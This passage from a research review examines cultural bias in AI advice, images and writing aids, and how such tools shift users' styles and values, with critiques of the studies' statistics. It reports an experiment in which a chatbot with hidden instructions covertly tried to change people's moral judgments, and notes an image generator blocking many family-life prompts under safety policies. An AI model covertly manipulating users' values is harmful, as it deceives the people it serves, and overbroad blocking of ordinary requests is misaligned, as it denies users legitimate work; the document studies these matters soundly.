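The judges may also share the leaning they were supposed to detect, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, and no human scored the replies. The judges' instructions were also ambiguous, because they had to score autonomy, deference to authority and family separately but were given only one scale, from "strongly collectivist" to "strongly individualist". DeepSeek-V3's average family score of 2.77 could therefore mean that the replies gave family too little weight, as the paper concludes, or that they were slightly collectivist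 on family matters.

The clearest surviving result is that the advice changed when the user named a country. These are the judges' average scores:

| Country | Own language, country not named | Own language, country named | English, country named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
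| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |

Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of naming the country, because the language was the same and the judges knew the country in both cases. Naming it made the advice less individualist in seven of the nine countries, by about half a point in Mexico and hardly at all in Russia. It made the advice slightly more individualist in Brazil and Germany. Each figure is an average of only 30 replies, so the small changes may be due to chance.

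Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because the judges may score the same words differently when they believe the user is Indian rather than German. The Nigerian data offer a partial check. When no country was named, the Nigerian and American prompts were identical, and the judges' average scores were 4.17 and 4.23 respectively, so telling the judges that the user was Nigerian made little difference. A third of the replies behind Nigeria's +1.85 were to these prompts, which gave the models no indication that the user was Nigerian.

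The language of the prompt had smaller effects when the user named a country in both versions, and writing in the local language did not reliably bring more collectivist advice. Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference.

All three models come from American companies, so the audit cannot show whether other leading models lean the same way. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) audited both Western and Chinese models. They report that the Western models prioritized values such as autonomy, while the Chinese models prioritized values such as harmony. Most of the questionnaire studies found a less clear national split.

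None of the 840 replies went to a person who needed advice, so the audit cannot show whether such people would want this advice or follow it, or whether following it would leave them better or worse off. A wife who has said she wants to keep her career may be grateful for a reply that scores 5.

Audits of real conversations avoid the problem of invented users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) extracted 3,307 distinct values from Claude's replies in hundreds of thousands of conversations. Such audits show which values a model expresses when people ask their own questions. But a transcript usually ends before the person acts, so it is weak evidence of how the advice affected them.

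### The questions people ask

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, studied what people in different countries are curious about and whether models can imitate it. They collected questions on 16 topics that users in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. They then told six models to pose as someone from each country and write questions on the same topics.

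On family and relationships, one Argentine user asked, "Do I miss someone with whom I didn't have a relationship?" Llama 3, writing as an Argentine, generated a question about how to balance individual freedom with family responsibilities. The user's question is about somebody's love life, while the model's reads like a textbook summary of individualism and collectivism.

Borah and colleagues tested whether the questions fitted four predictions based on Hofstede's dimensions. They used software that counts words in psychological categories, and they published results for people and four of the models:

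| Prediction | People | Llama 3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western countries are more individualist, Asian and Latin American ones more collectivist | Mixed | Fits | Does not fit | Mixed | Mixed |
| Emerging economies avoid uncertainty more than English-speaking countries | Mixed | Does not fit | Does not fit | Mixed | Mixed |
| Western countries are the most indulgent | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Mixed | Mixed |
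| Asian countries are more oriented towards the future | Mixed | Mixed | Does not fit | Mixed | Mixed |

People's questions clearly fitted only one prediction, the one about indulgence. The models' questions fitted the predictions in two of 16 cases, both from Llama 3 8B. One of those cases concerned individualism, where the model's questions matched Hofstede's account of national differences but people's questions did not clearly match it.

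These results are only weak evidence against Hofstede. People who post on an anonymous website don't represent their whole country, and Borah and colleagues suggest that anonymity may free them from social norms. Counting words is also a crude way to detect individualism, especially in questions translated into English with Google Translate.

The models also made countries look too similar. On measures of style such as ambiguity and open-endedness, the standard deviation was 0.079 for people's questions and 0.029 for the models'. The models' style was closest to that of people in Western countries and furthest from that of East Asians. There was no such regional pattern in the choice of topics. Llama 3 8B's rankings of topics by interest agreed best with the real ones for Argentina, France and Brazil, and ran in the opposite direction for Mexico and the United Kingdom.

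Part of the gap between people and models may come from the instructions. Borah and colleagues told the models to write questions "based on your cultural context", which invites questions about culture, while the Yahoo! users received no such instruction.

### When politeness means refusing

Manners are easier to audit than values, because researchers can specify in advance what a good reply would do. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) studied *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. An Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger after a ride, "Be my guest this time." An outsider might thank the driver and leave, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a ritual and insist on paying.

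The researchers wrote 450 role-play scenarios and used academic and cultural references to set the expected response for each. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. Taarof was the polite response in 70% of them and out of place in the rest, as when an employee offers the boss a traditional tea from the employee's own culture and a refusal could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation. Unlike the judges in the advice audit, it was given the whole scenario and the expected response. It agreed with human judgments in 94% of a sample of 50.

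Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, replied appropriately in 34% to 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof, and in 76% to 93% of those that did not. Small groups of people answered 30 of the scenarios for comparison:

| Who answered | Appropriate when taarof was expected | Appropriate when it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
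| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Even native speakers departed from the expected response almost a fifth of the time, so not every Iranian follows the written norm. Each group had only 11 people, so the human percentages are rough.

A general test of politeness missed the problem. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were appropriate in the Persian scenario. Typical failures were accepting an offer straight away or making a request directly, which would be courteous in many other places.

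Ignorance of taarof does not fully explain the failures. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. These models evidently knew much of what they needed but did not apply it in English, even though the prompts said that the scene was in Iran. Removing the mention of Iran from the English prompts hardly affected the larger models. In the advice audit, by contrast, models responded more to the name of the country than to the language. Findings about how models respond to a cultural cue may therefore not carry over from manners to advice, or from older models to newer ones.

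Models can also remove cultural markers from text that people have written themselves. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 outputs across varieties of English and found that models removed 10.26% of these markers on average. Markers of politeness and relationship, such as honorifics, disappeared 1.9 times as often as distinctive vocabulary. The outputs often kept the original meaning, so a check on meaning alone would not detect the loss. The rate of removal varied almost sixfold between models, which suggests that a model can edit text while removing fewer markers. A user may want local phrasing removed from a message to an overseas bank, but probably not from one to an uncle.

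### Images and their local critics

Image prompts rarely have one right answer, so researchers ask people who know the culture to judge the results. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well, many of them academics or workers in museums and the arts. Participants suggested subjects, which the researchers turned into 120 prompts for four image generators. The participants then discussed a selection of the images.

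Some failures were plain errors. A request for Heer Ranjha, a famous Punjabi love story about two young country people, produced a lone man dressed like a monarch. The generators could imitate Monet and Picasso but not well-known South Asian painters. Other images were recognisable but relied on clichés. A request for people spending their day in Peshawar produced people on a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and one Pakistani participant noted that the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork were missing.

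Many complaints were that images showed a neighbouring culture rather than a Western one. Images for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi writing, and participants thought that a "South Asian family" looked Indian. Within India, the images favoured upper-caste and northern customs. Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, but a prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced an upper-caste celebration. A scale from individualism to collectivism cannot describe these mistakes, because the missing culture and the one shown in its place may both count as collectivist. A later study, *Back to the Communities* (2025), found similar mixing elsewhere. A participant from Kazakhstan said that AI often blended in features from other Central Asian countries.

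Qadri and colleagues say that their work is not a systematic evaluation, and each participant saw images for only four or five prompts. But unlike a score, the study includes people's own explanations of why an image bothers them. Some Bangladeshis said that others had taken them for Indians all their lives, and a Pakistani participant found it disturbing to see an outsider's picture of their culture. The researchers had asked participants to examine the images critically, so their distress does not show how often ordinary users feel the same.

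*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) measured such failures on a larger scale. The study used 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals in ten countries to produce 3,637 images from four newer generators. Three people from the relevant country rated how well each image matched what the prompt stated and what it implied. A picture of a Hindu wedding, for example, might show the bride and groom but omit the sacred fire.

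The images missed cultural expectations 44% of the time. Of these failures, 68% involved something explicitly requested in the prompt and 49% something only implied, with some images failing in both ways. So in roughly 30% of all cases, the generator did not properly draw what the user had asked for. Some of these may be ordinary failures to follow instructions. The study did not measure how often the generators make such mistakes on prompts without a cultural setting.

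Raters from the same country often disagreed. Their agreement on how well an image matched its prompt was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Raters flagged stereotypes more often for Asian countries, particularly Japan and Iran. Google's Imagen 3 blocked 29.5% of the prompts, mainly under its safety policies against depicting children. This limited what the study could examine, and such policies make it harder to portray family life in any culture.

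### Counting what is missing

An audit can also look for places and peoples that a model leaves out. Qadri's study of cultural erasure did this with two older Google models. For one of them, PaLM, raters marked the themes in 2,500 descriptions it generated of 50 cities. Eight of the ten cities with the most cultural descriptions were Western, while nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. Raters found cultural themes in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities, although one of the five prompts asked directly about culture. They found economic themes in 20.0%, more than for any other continent.

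The raters were 11 professional data labellers in India, who may not have known all 50 cities well. Culture and economy were about equally common in PaLM's descriptions of African cities, so the study's comparison of continents does not mean that PaLM described those cities mainly in economic terms.

The other test asked PaLM 2 which city to visit for someone who likes art, history, museums and so on. In 280 answers, PaLM 2 never recommended a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa. Cities in Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers, and those in Western Europe and Eastern Asia each appeared in 41%. Some well-represented regions had very little variety. Every recommendation in Northern Europe was London, and 94% of those in Western Europe were Paris. South Asian cities appeared mostly when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

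These omissions are striking, but any short list of cities leaves out most of the world. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, set out what an auditor has to specify before calling an omission erasure. An output erases something if a better alternative would give that thing more emphasis. The alternative is better if it does less to repeat a pattern that ought not to continue, such as a history of ignoring a people. The auditor also has to specify what knowledge the output should reflect. For example, a summary of a news article does not erase someone's nationality if the article never mentioned it.

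In the travel test, the pattern is the long neglect of African culture in Western media, and the relevant knowledge is what the world's cities offer visitors. The alternative is harder to choose. Recommendations in proportion to population would include many African cities, while recommendations based on where tourists already go might include few and would repeat the neglect the audit was meant to detect. Liu and colleagues' definition leaves auditors to choose which list a travel assistant should produce, but requires them to state and defend their choice.

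## Experiments with people using AI

An audit can show what a model writes, but not what people do with it. To study people's behavior, researchers can randomly assign them to different versions of a tool, or to no tool. The groups should then be alike on average in every other respect, so if their behavior differs by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the tool.

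Researchers cannot randomly assign people to countries. If AI suggestions change Indians' writing more than Americans', an experiment can show that the suggestions affected both groups, but not why they affected Indians more. The two groups differ in language, income and experience with AI as well as in values.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics were meant to range from visible symbols of a culture to its underlying values.

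Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. This group included 36 of the 60 participants in India and 29 of the 58 in the United States. Each suggestion was at most ten words long, and pressing a key added it to the text. The model received the topic but not the writer's country. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

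Indians used the AI's suggestions more than Americans did. On average, 53% of an Indian participant's text came from the AI (a reliance score of 0.53), compared with 42% of an American's. A newer experiment adapted the same tasks for 149 people and found a wider gap, with scores of 0.51 for Indians and 0.22 for Americans under ordinary conditions (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*). That experiment mainly tested whether a chart of values attributed to the AI would make people rely on it less, and one of the chart's three versions clearly did.

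Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more productivity from the AI suggestions, but the time savings do not support this. Indians took an average of 278 seconds per text without suggestions and 180 with them, a reduction of 35%. The Americans' average fell from 232 seconds to 161, a reduction of 30%. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

The conclusion is based on another measure, words written per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other four, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1. Indians may therefore have scored lower only because they accepted more suggestions. The measure also includes words people typed themselves, so it does not isolate what they gained from the AI.

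To find out whether the texts became more alike, the researchers used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its content. They compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is higher for more similar texts. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations.

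Some increase in similarity was almost inevitable, since about half the words came from one model writing on the same topics. Texts also became more alike within each country. To see which group's writing had moved more towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared the texts Indians wrote with AI to those Americans wrote without it, and did the reverse. Indians' AI-assisted texts moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. This fits the idea that GPT-4o's style is closer to American writing. But Indians also kept more of the AI's words, which could produce the same pattern.

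The leave emails are the most interesting evidence because they don't mention festivals or national dishes, which would reveal the writer's country. A simple program could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% when they had AI suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted emails. The suggestions seem to have removed most of the differences in style that the program relied on, though the test used only 65 AI-assisted emails.

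There is less evidence that the AI changed people's choice of subject. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 who had AI suggestions. Three people who had suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of those who wrote alone. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### A statistical error

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to modify the AI's suggestions more often, and take this as a sign that the suggestions suited them less well. Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, and Americans in 59.4%. This difference is not highly significant, contrary to what the reported test suggests.

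The researchers drew a random sample of the tasks, allowing the same task to appear more than once, and calculated the two percentages. They did this 100 times. Such resampling, known as bootstrapping, is a standard way to estimate how much a result might have varied by chance. The standard deviation of the resampled percentages was 4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans, so the uncertainty of the gap between them is:

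√(4.2² + 4.8²) ≈ 6.4 points

The 4.1-point gap is smaller than its uncertainty. Each resample used only 80% of the tasks, but full-sized resamples would only reduce the uncertainty to about 5.7 points, which is still larger than the gap. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that Indians modified suggestions in more tasks.

The mistake came in the next step. The researchers treated the 100 percentages for each country as 100 separate observations and ran a t-test on them. Such a test divides the uncertainty by the square root of the number of observations:

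t ≈ 4.1 ÷ (6.4 ÷ √100) ≈ 6.4

This is close to the published value of 6.48. All the resamples came from the same 65 people who had used the AI, so a value this high is not the overwhelming evidence it would normally be. With 10,000 resamples, t would have been about 64, but the researchers would have learned nothing more about anyone's writing.

The measure is also likely to show a difference simply because people who accept more suggestions have more opportunities to change one. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Indians again accepted more suggestions, but the two groups modified them at similar rates.

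The test of the similarity results has a related problem, because it treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts and each text appears in many pairs. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may well be real, but it is less certain than the published statistics imply. A better test would repeatedly shuffle the "AI" and "no AI" labels among the people in each country and count how often a rise this large appeared by chance.

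### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

All the suggestions in that experiment came from the same model, so it could not show the effect of an AI with a different style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's style in an experiment with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

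The styles come from a distinction made by the anthropologist Edward Hall. In *high-context* communication, people express themselves indirectly and rely on the situation and the relationship to convey much of their meaning. In *low-context* communication, they state their meaning explicitly. Researchers usually associate the first with Japan and the second with the United States.

High-context style often goes with collectivism, but the two are distinct. In one of the experiment's high-context drafts, the writer asks for leave at short notice, against the boss's known policy, to attend a friend's wedding. The wording is deferential ("I apologize for this selfish request"), but the writer is still asking the boss to make an exception.

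Each participant wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one asking for the leave, one objecting to a change in a project, and one turning down an assignment. Everyone wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could press a button to get a ready-made draft and could edit or ignore it. One draft was low-context and the other high-context, and the order varied between participants.

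Sakai and colleagues measured style by counting indirect and softening expressions, such as hedges, apologies and polite forms of request. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained significantly more of them. The table shows how the number per 100 words changed when people used the drafts:

| Draft | Japanese participants | American participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-context | −3.70 | −0.53 |
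| High-context | +0.23 | +4.90 |

The draft clearly affected the final email. The difference between the two rows is the best estimate of its effect, because the order of the drafts varied, while the email without AI always came first. This difference is 3.93 expressions per 100 words for Japanese participants and 5.43 for Americans.

The changes were also much larger when the draft did not match the style associated with the writer's country. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive. Their tests do not quite establish this, because they check only whether the two drafts led to different results, and equal shifts in opposite directions would also have passed. The difference in size is probably real, though, because the averages are so far apart.

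This may simply be because people keep most of the draft they are given. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in a final email came from the draft. For example, a draft might have 10 softening expressions per 100 words. If an American who normally uses 5 and a Japanese person who normally uses 9 both keep 90% of the draft and write the rest in their usual style, their emails will have 9.5 and 9.9. The American's style has changed by 4.5 and the Japanese person's by only 0.9, although both treated the draft the same way. People whose usual style is furthest from the draft's therefore change the most. The results do not show that people are more easily influenced by a style foreign to them.

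Everyday effects are probably smaller than those in the experiment, because the researchers chose the most sharply contrasting drafts from 54 candidates by three models. All the low-context drafts they chose came from English prompts, and all the high-context ones came from Japanese prompts. Across all 54 candidates, Japanese prompts produced an average of 10.48 softening expressions per 100 words, compared with 7.75 for English prompts. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese will therefore usually get something closer to the local style than the experiment's low-context drafts.

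The analysis also includes only people who opened both drafts, which meant 86 of 89 eligible Japanese participants but 89 of 139 Americans. Some of the excluded Americans said they preferred to use their own words or distrusted AI on delicate matters. The American results therefore apply to people who were willing to use a draft rather than to American employees in general.

### Humanlike chatbots in six countries

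Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, studied how people respond to a chatbot's manner. In their experiment, 2,400 people (400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food, knowing that it was an AI.

The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability. Humanlike versions had a personal name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied their response speed, while machine-like versions had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style. Sociable versions showed warmth and asked follow-up questions, while the others kept to the facts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations.

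People rated the most humanlike chatbot as more human, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. They also sent it more messages, perhaps because it wrote more itself. But they did not trust it more. In a game played for real money, participants decided how many of 100 points to give the chatbot, which received triple that amount and chose how much to return. They gave almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. With about 600 people per version, the experiment could rule out all but small effects on trust.

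In Brazil, humanlike design increased engagement, reported trust, people's wish to use the chatbot again and their sense that it would make a good friend. In Japan, the version with a human name and a casual style but little warmth lowered reported trust, the wish to use it again and the sense of it as a friend. This result does not show that Japanese users dislike all humanlike design.

These country results are only suggestive, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country analyses exploratory. Each chatbot had about 100 users per country, too few to detect small effects reliably. The researchers compared three chatbots with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. Even if design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The researchers also wrote a preregistration, but an upload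 problem kept it from being filed, so nobody can check the published analysis against a dated plan.

### Is individualism behind the country differences?

| | Writing suggestions | Email drafts | Humanlike chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 60 Indians, 58 Americans | 86 Japanese, 89 Americans | 2,400 in six countries |
| What the researchers varied | Suggestions or none | Low- or high-context draft | Presentation and sociability |
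| Main effect | Faster writing, more similar texts | Emails took on the draft's style | More messages, no more trust overall |
| Main country difference | Indians used more AI text | Each group changed more with the mismatched draft | Reported trust up in Brazil, down in Japan |

The findings in the third row of the table are causal because the researchers controlled what people received. The last row does not show which features of a country make its people respond differently.

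Individualism is a weak explanation for some of these differences. Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants a short values survey, and the two countries differed significantly on eight of ten values. They did not differ significantly on self-direction, which covers independent thought and choice and is the closest of the ten to individualism. The Indian participants may have used more suggestions because English was a second language for most of them, or because they trusted AI more.

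Language cannot explain why the Japanese participants were more ready to open a draft, since each group wrote in its own language. Individualism does not obviously explain it either, because newer individualism scores for Japan and the United States are almost the same. Employees in two countries can therefore write to their bosses quite differently without a large gap in individualism. Another possible reason is attitudes to AI, which vary widely in surveys.

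The chatbot results also do not follow the individualist–collectivist scale. The most humanlike design made the chatbot seem significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Both groups mix countries that usually score high on individualism with countries that usually score low.

Researchers could test the explanation more directly by measuring each participant's individualism and checking whether it predicts their response within each country as well as between countries. Gao and colleagues did something similar with a broader set of values. Among people who saw the chart of values attributed to the AI, those whose own answers differed more from the chart used less of the AI's text. This is only a correlation, since people with unusual values may also write more independently.

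### How long the effects last

None of the three main experiments followed people beyond a single session. An employee who sends a blunt email written by an AI may go back to apologising in the next one. Researchers have to test people again without the AI to detect a lasting change.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran a short preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Participants wrote advice about three real dilemmas, including one about an 18-year-old whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. After each dilemma, they answered a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

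The conversations shifted people's answers towards what the researchers call personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with the group that only read. The shift was similar for all three models. By the end of the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared.

The shift came mainly from values concerning achievement and power, and much less from those concerning independence. Individualist societies are no more competitive than others, so a rise in ambition does not clearly show that users became more individualist. People's ratings of their concern for others hardly fell. The researchers did not score whether the advice itself became more individualist. The conversations also took several minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent on the dilemma may explain part of the shift.

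A chatbot instructed to persuade may have a longer-lasting effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot with hidden instructions to change their minds then discussed half of the acts with them. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in this way did not change significantly.

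The design makes the size of this effect uncertain. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. Even so, changing someone's opinion about one case of favouritism is a much narrower effect than changing their values.

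Some experiments have lasted for weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had participants talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, varying the topic and whether they typed or spoke. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks, and checked four weeks later whether they were still doing so. Neither compared systems with different cultural leanings. To find out whether AI makes people more individualist, researchers would have to give such systems to people in several countries for months and measure their values some time after they stopped using them.

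## Surveys of what people in different societies want from AI

People in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research. One possible explanation is that collectivist societies accept AI more readily, perhaps because their members are used to adjusting to the people and things around them. Surveys can test this more directly than experiments with writing tools or chatbots, since respondents say what they want. But the countries also differ in wealth, age and much else, and the effects of these differences are easy to mistake for effects of culture.

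### Control over AI and connection with it

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, based their predictions on the distinction between independent and interdependent views of the self, which Hazel Markus, one of the researchers, helped develop. People with an independent view see their surroundings as a passive background that they act on, so they should want AI, as part of those surroundings, to stay in the background and follow instructions. People with an interdependent view expect their surroundings to influence them too, so an AI with initiative or feelings should seem less out of place to them. The researchers expected European Americans to hold the independent view and Chinese people the interdependent one. They expected African Americans to be in between, because earlier research had found both views among them.

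In a pilot survey to check the premise, 373 people chose one of seven pictures to show the ideal relationship between a person and the environment. The scale ran from 1, where the environment strongly influences the person, to 7, where the person strongly influences the environment. Chinese respondents averaged 3.62, African Americans 4.20 and European Americans 4.47. The two American groups did not differ significantly, and all three averages were within half a point of the middle of the scale.

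New participants took the main survey. Each read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to have control over the system and to feel connected with it, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). They also chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs, four of which appear in the table.

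| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI should set the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |

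Chinese respondents rated control over AI 0.49 points lower than European Americans did, and connection with AI 1.20 points higher. European Americans clearly preferred control to connection, while Chinese respondents valued control almost as much as connection.

Differences in how the two groups use rating scales cannot easily explain this. A tendency to choose high numbers would have raised the Chinese ratings of control as well as connection. A tendency to choose the middle would have pulled the Chinese ratings of connection towards 3, but they were further from 3 than the European American ratings were. Nor could that tendency have affected responses to the paired descriptions, which had no middle option.

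The samples differed in age, gender and income as well as culture. The Chinese respondents were 31.7 years old on average, compared with 40.4 for European Americans and 37 for African Americans. Men made up 70% of the Chinese sample but only 46% of the European American one, and the Chinese respondents placed higher on their country's income scale. When Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, a gap of 0.44 points remained for control and 1.25 for connection, so these factors explain little of it. Unmeasured differences, such as education or occupation, might explain more.

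Age differences between samples are a common problem in online surveys. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) surveyed 829 people in four countries. Its Chinese respondents were 32.5 years old on average, and its American respondents were 42.0. Only 11% of the Chinese sample was 50 or older, compared with 31% of the American sample.

The biggest weakness of the study by Ge and colleagues is that its main survey did not ask how participants viewed the self. The pilot did, but with different participants, so it is unknown whether the Chinese respondents who wanted connection with AI were those with an interdependent view of the self. Ge and colleagues tested a later step in their argument. Ratings of control and connection statistically accounted for about 44% of the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents in how active they wanted AI to be. This suggests that people's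 answers about AI were consistent with one another, but it does not explain why they gave those answers.

The African American and European American results are a little easier to compare, because both groups took the same survey in the same language. African Americans valued connection with AI about half a point more than European Americans did, and the two groups valued control about equally. It is unclear whether individualism explains the difference, since the studies that Oyserman and colleagues pooled found European Americans no more individualist than African Americans.

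### The Moral Machine

The best-known use of the individualist–collectivist scale in AI design is *The Moral Machine experiment*, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in Nature in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups should die. The groups differed in features such as the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The website collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

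Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People in individualist countries more strongly preferred saving the larger group, while those in collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues suggested that individualist cultures stress the value of each person, while collectivist ones stress respect for older people. They warned that this difference could be an obstacle to a universal ethics for machines.

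When Awad and colleagues grouped countries by their answers, the preference for sparing the young was weakest in a cluster that included many Asian countries and strongest in one that included much of Latin America. Hofstede scored many countries in both regions as collectivist, so collectivism does not necessarily imply respect for elders. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

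The sample was also self-selected, and most users were young men who had been to college. A Brazilian student and a Japanese student who both enjoy such puzzles may be more alike than Brazilians and Japanese people in general, or may differ in ways that their compatriots don't.

The website also made people choose between two groups, even if they thought the car should ignore the difference between them. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people wanted self-driving cars to treat human lives equally when the survey offered that answer. A country's apparent preference for the young may therefore reflect what people choose when they cannot choose equality. The same problem arose when researchers forced GPT-4o to value lives by nationality.

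### What people want AI to leave alone

*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Google researchers of 5,629 people in 13 countries, conducted in late 2024 and early 2025. Respondents chose, from 19 social identities, the three they considered most important when thinking about culture. Religion or tradition came first, at 48%, followed by family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%).

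The answers about family are not what one would expect from the individualist–collectivist scale. Americans chose family most often, at 48%, while only 18% of Indonesians did. Respondents could pick only three identities, and most Indonesians chose ethnicity and religion, so the low figure doesn't mean that they care less about their families. Still, the result suggests that a system designed around family loyalty could miss what many people in a collectivist country consider most central to their culture.

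The survey also asked people whether their culture has aspects that generative AI should never represent. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. Italy (41%) was close to the United Arab Emirates (42%), and the United States (32%) was above South Korea (28%), so individualism does not explain these answers well either. In most countries, a fifth to a third of people were unsure.

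People who said yes gave very different examples. Some Nigerians named prayers, some Americans slavery and some Germans Hitler. One German wanted AI to depict no people at all, because there are so many fake images. A Brazilian objected to commercial images of samba or Carnival that ignored their context. These wishes can conflict with other people's. For example, a model that refused to discuss slavery would satisfy some respondents but leave out an important part of American history.

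Van Liemt and colleagues call the sample nationally representative, but according to their table of ages, every Nigerian respondent was under 35 and more than half of the Americans were under 25. Either the table is wrong or the survey reached mainly young people in some countries.

### Trust in 47 countries

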